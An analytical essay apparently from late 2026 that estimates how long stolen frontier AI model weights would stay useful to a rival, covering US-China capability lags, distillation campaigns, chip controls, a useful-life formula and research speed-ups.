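| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | About 1.5 or 5, depending on the index |

The lag may now be growing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. This may close much of the gap in the chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months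 to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months.

### The gap to unreleased models

Most of these estimates are backward-looking, measuring how long ago American developers had a model as good as the best Chinese one today. A thief cares about how long it would take to get a model as good as the stolen one by other means. The two periods are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need roughly eight and a half to 11 months to catch up, about twice the backward-looking gap on the same index.

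Even this estimate counts from the launch. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks earlier, so someone who stole it then might have had a lead of 10 to 12 months.

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that this difference in timing is probably the main reason Chinese models seem to keep up. Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months, which Chinese developers can use to improve their scores. Lambert thinks it very likely that the American companies' internal models are far better than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has. Outsiders can't check this, but it fits the dates for Mythos Preview.

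### How much distillation explains

If Chinese developers keep up by training on American models' answers, the lag depends partly on how well American companies can stop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers during training. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

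The campaigns then got bigger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet.

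China rejects the accusation. Its embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

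The technical evidence is closer to the second view. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. Chinese developers have about a tenth as much computing power as American ones. If "several" means three, distillation would close about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. It can reduce the computing power needed for a narrow skill by much more. Lambert points out that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by giving it much more practice on tasks, and distillation can't supply those tasks or the computers to run them.

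American officials have also claimed that Kimi K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable model, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so Kimi's developers had time to use it in the last stage of training but hardly for the whole model.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion weights, the copy scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8. A copy with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. A distiller can't query a model that the developer keeps in-house, whereas a thief may be able to steal it. The developer can also cut off a distiller's access partway through. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of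 "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that models built this way may not stay competitive as detection improves.

The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence for Kratsios's argument, since one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. But the safeguards have not stopped Z.ai's progress. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

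### Calculating the useful life

The time for which a stolen model is better than anything the thief could otherwise have is roughly:

useful life = lag + time stolen before release − time to deploy

The lag is the time from a model's release until an equivalent is available. If the lag is seven months, a model stolen at release and deployed a month later is useful for six months. A model stolen three months before release, with the same month to deploy, is useful for nine.

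| Case | Lag | Stolen before release | Time to deploy | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 months | 0 | 1 month | 6 months |
| Early theft | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| Short lag | 4 months | 0 | 1 month | 3 months |
| Long lag | 11 months | 0 | 1 month | 10 months |
| Slow deployment | 7 months | 0 | 6 months | 1 month |
| Short lag, slow deployment | 4 months | 0 | 6 months | None |

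Changing any input by a month changes the stolen model's useful life by a month, which matters most when the lag is short. An extra month spent deploying the model uses up a third of its useful life in the short-lag case and a tenth in the long-lag case. Hobbyists have run leaked models within a week, but Scale AI took six and a half months to announce a military version of Llama 3, so a slow organisation could waste most of the advantage.

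The advantage also shrinks as the thief's other options improve. In the starting case, the thief begins six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and that lead shrinks to zero over six months, averaging three months. With a lag of 14 months, the longest in Epoch AI's record, the lead would average six and a half months and last 13 months. Measured as average lead times duration, the second theft is worth nearly five times as much as the first, although the lag is only twice as long.

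American measures to block distillation and restrict chips are meant to slow rivals down. But the longer rivals take to catch up, the more valuable the weights are to steal, so better security becomes more important as these measures succeed. Having fewer chips would still limit how many copies a thief could run.

A thief that can steal repeatedly does much better. If a developer finishes a model every six months and the thief steals each one immediately, the thief has the newest model for five months out of every six. If it succeeds only once a year, each early theft still gives it nine useful months, so stopping every second theft would leave it without a useful stolen model for only three months a year, though its model would often be out of date. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised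 if it got many. The developer would also have to notice the first theft before it could respond.

Regular theft or distillation might lengthen the lag, too. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Chinese model partly on OpenAI's answers and warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work. East Germany's industries filed fewer patents when they received more stolen information.

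### If the stolen model speeds up research

The formula assumes that the theft doesn't change how fast the thief's own models improve. That assumption fails if the stolen model is good at AI research, like the one in Banerjee's example that makes research five times as fast. The thief would keep the benefit of that faster research even after the stolen model was obsolete.

A shortage of chips could greatly reduce this effect. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent on thinking and programming and five on waiting for experiments to run. A model that does the thinking and programming five times as fast cuts that part to one month, but the experiments still take five. The whole project then takes six months, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If experiments had taken eight of the ten months, the project would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

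| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed-up | Progress in six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 months |
| Half | 1.7 | 10 months |
| Four fifths | 1.2 | 7 months |

The thief is probably nearer the bottom of this table than the owner. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. But a good enough model might ease this limit by choosing better experiments or writing code that runs them faster on the same chips.

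Some of that help is already free. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing *kernels*, the small programs that make AI calculations run fast on a chip. Stealing Fable 5 would therefore have added little to this part of research.

Evidence on the overall speed-up in 2026 is thin. In April, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. That judgement may already be out of date, because scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months, which would mean two doublings since April.

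If AI speeds up research a lot, the developer benefits first and has more chips than its rivals. A rival without such a model would fall further behind, so a stolen model would stay useful for longer. Stealing the model might not put the rival in the lead, but could keep it competitive. The view that capabilities spread within months anyway is therefore most doubtful for the models that help most with research.

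### What the months are worth

A lag of four to eight months mostly just delays a criminal gang that wants help with hacking. It also gives defenders time to prepare, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, and a theft takes that time away.

A state could gain more from the same period, because the results can outlast the model's advantage. It would still have the secrets its spies stole in six months of hacking after a free model caught up. If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long, which could put new targets within reach. The developer would lose some of its lead over foreign rivals, but probably not many customers, since it could undercut the thief.

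Better measurements could narrow the disagreement considerably. CAISI could test each American model on private questions when its training ends, and later publish how long open-weight models took to match it. Researchers could also learn from the recent crackdown how much distillation matters, but only if they can separate the crackdown's effects from those of the chip rule that followed. They could perhaps do this by comparing companies that lost access to American models with those that mainly lost rented chips.

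A developer could test how much a newer model speeds up research by giving some of its teams the newest model and others one from seven months earlier, and varying how many chips each team has. Even a single theft could change who leads if the newest model helped nearly as much with few chips as with many. If it helped much only when chips were plentiful, a thief with few chips would gain little beyond the months in the formula.
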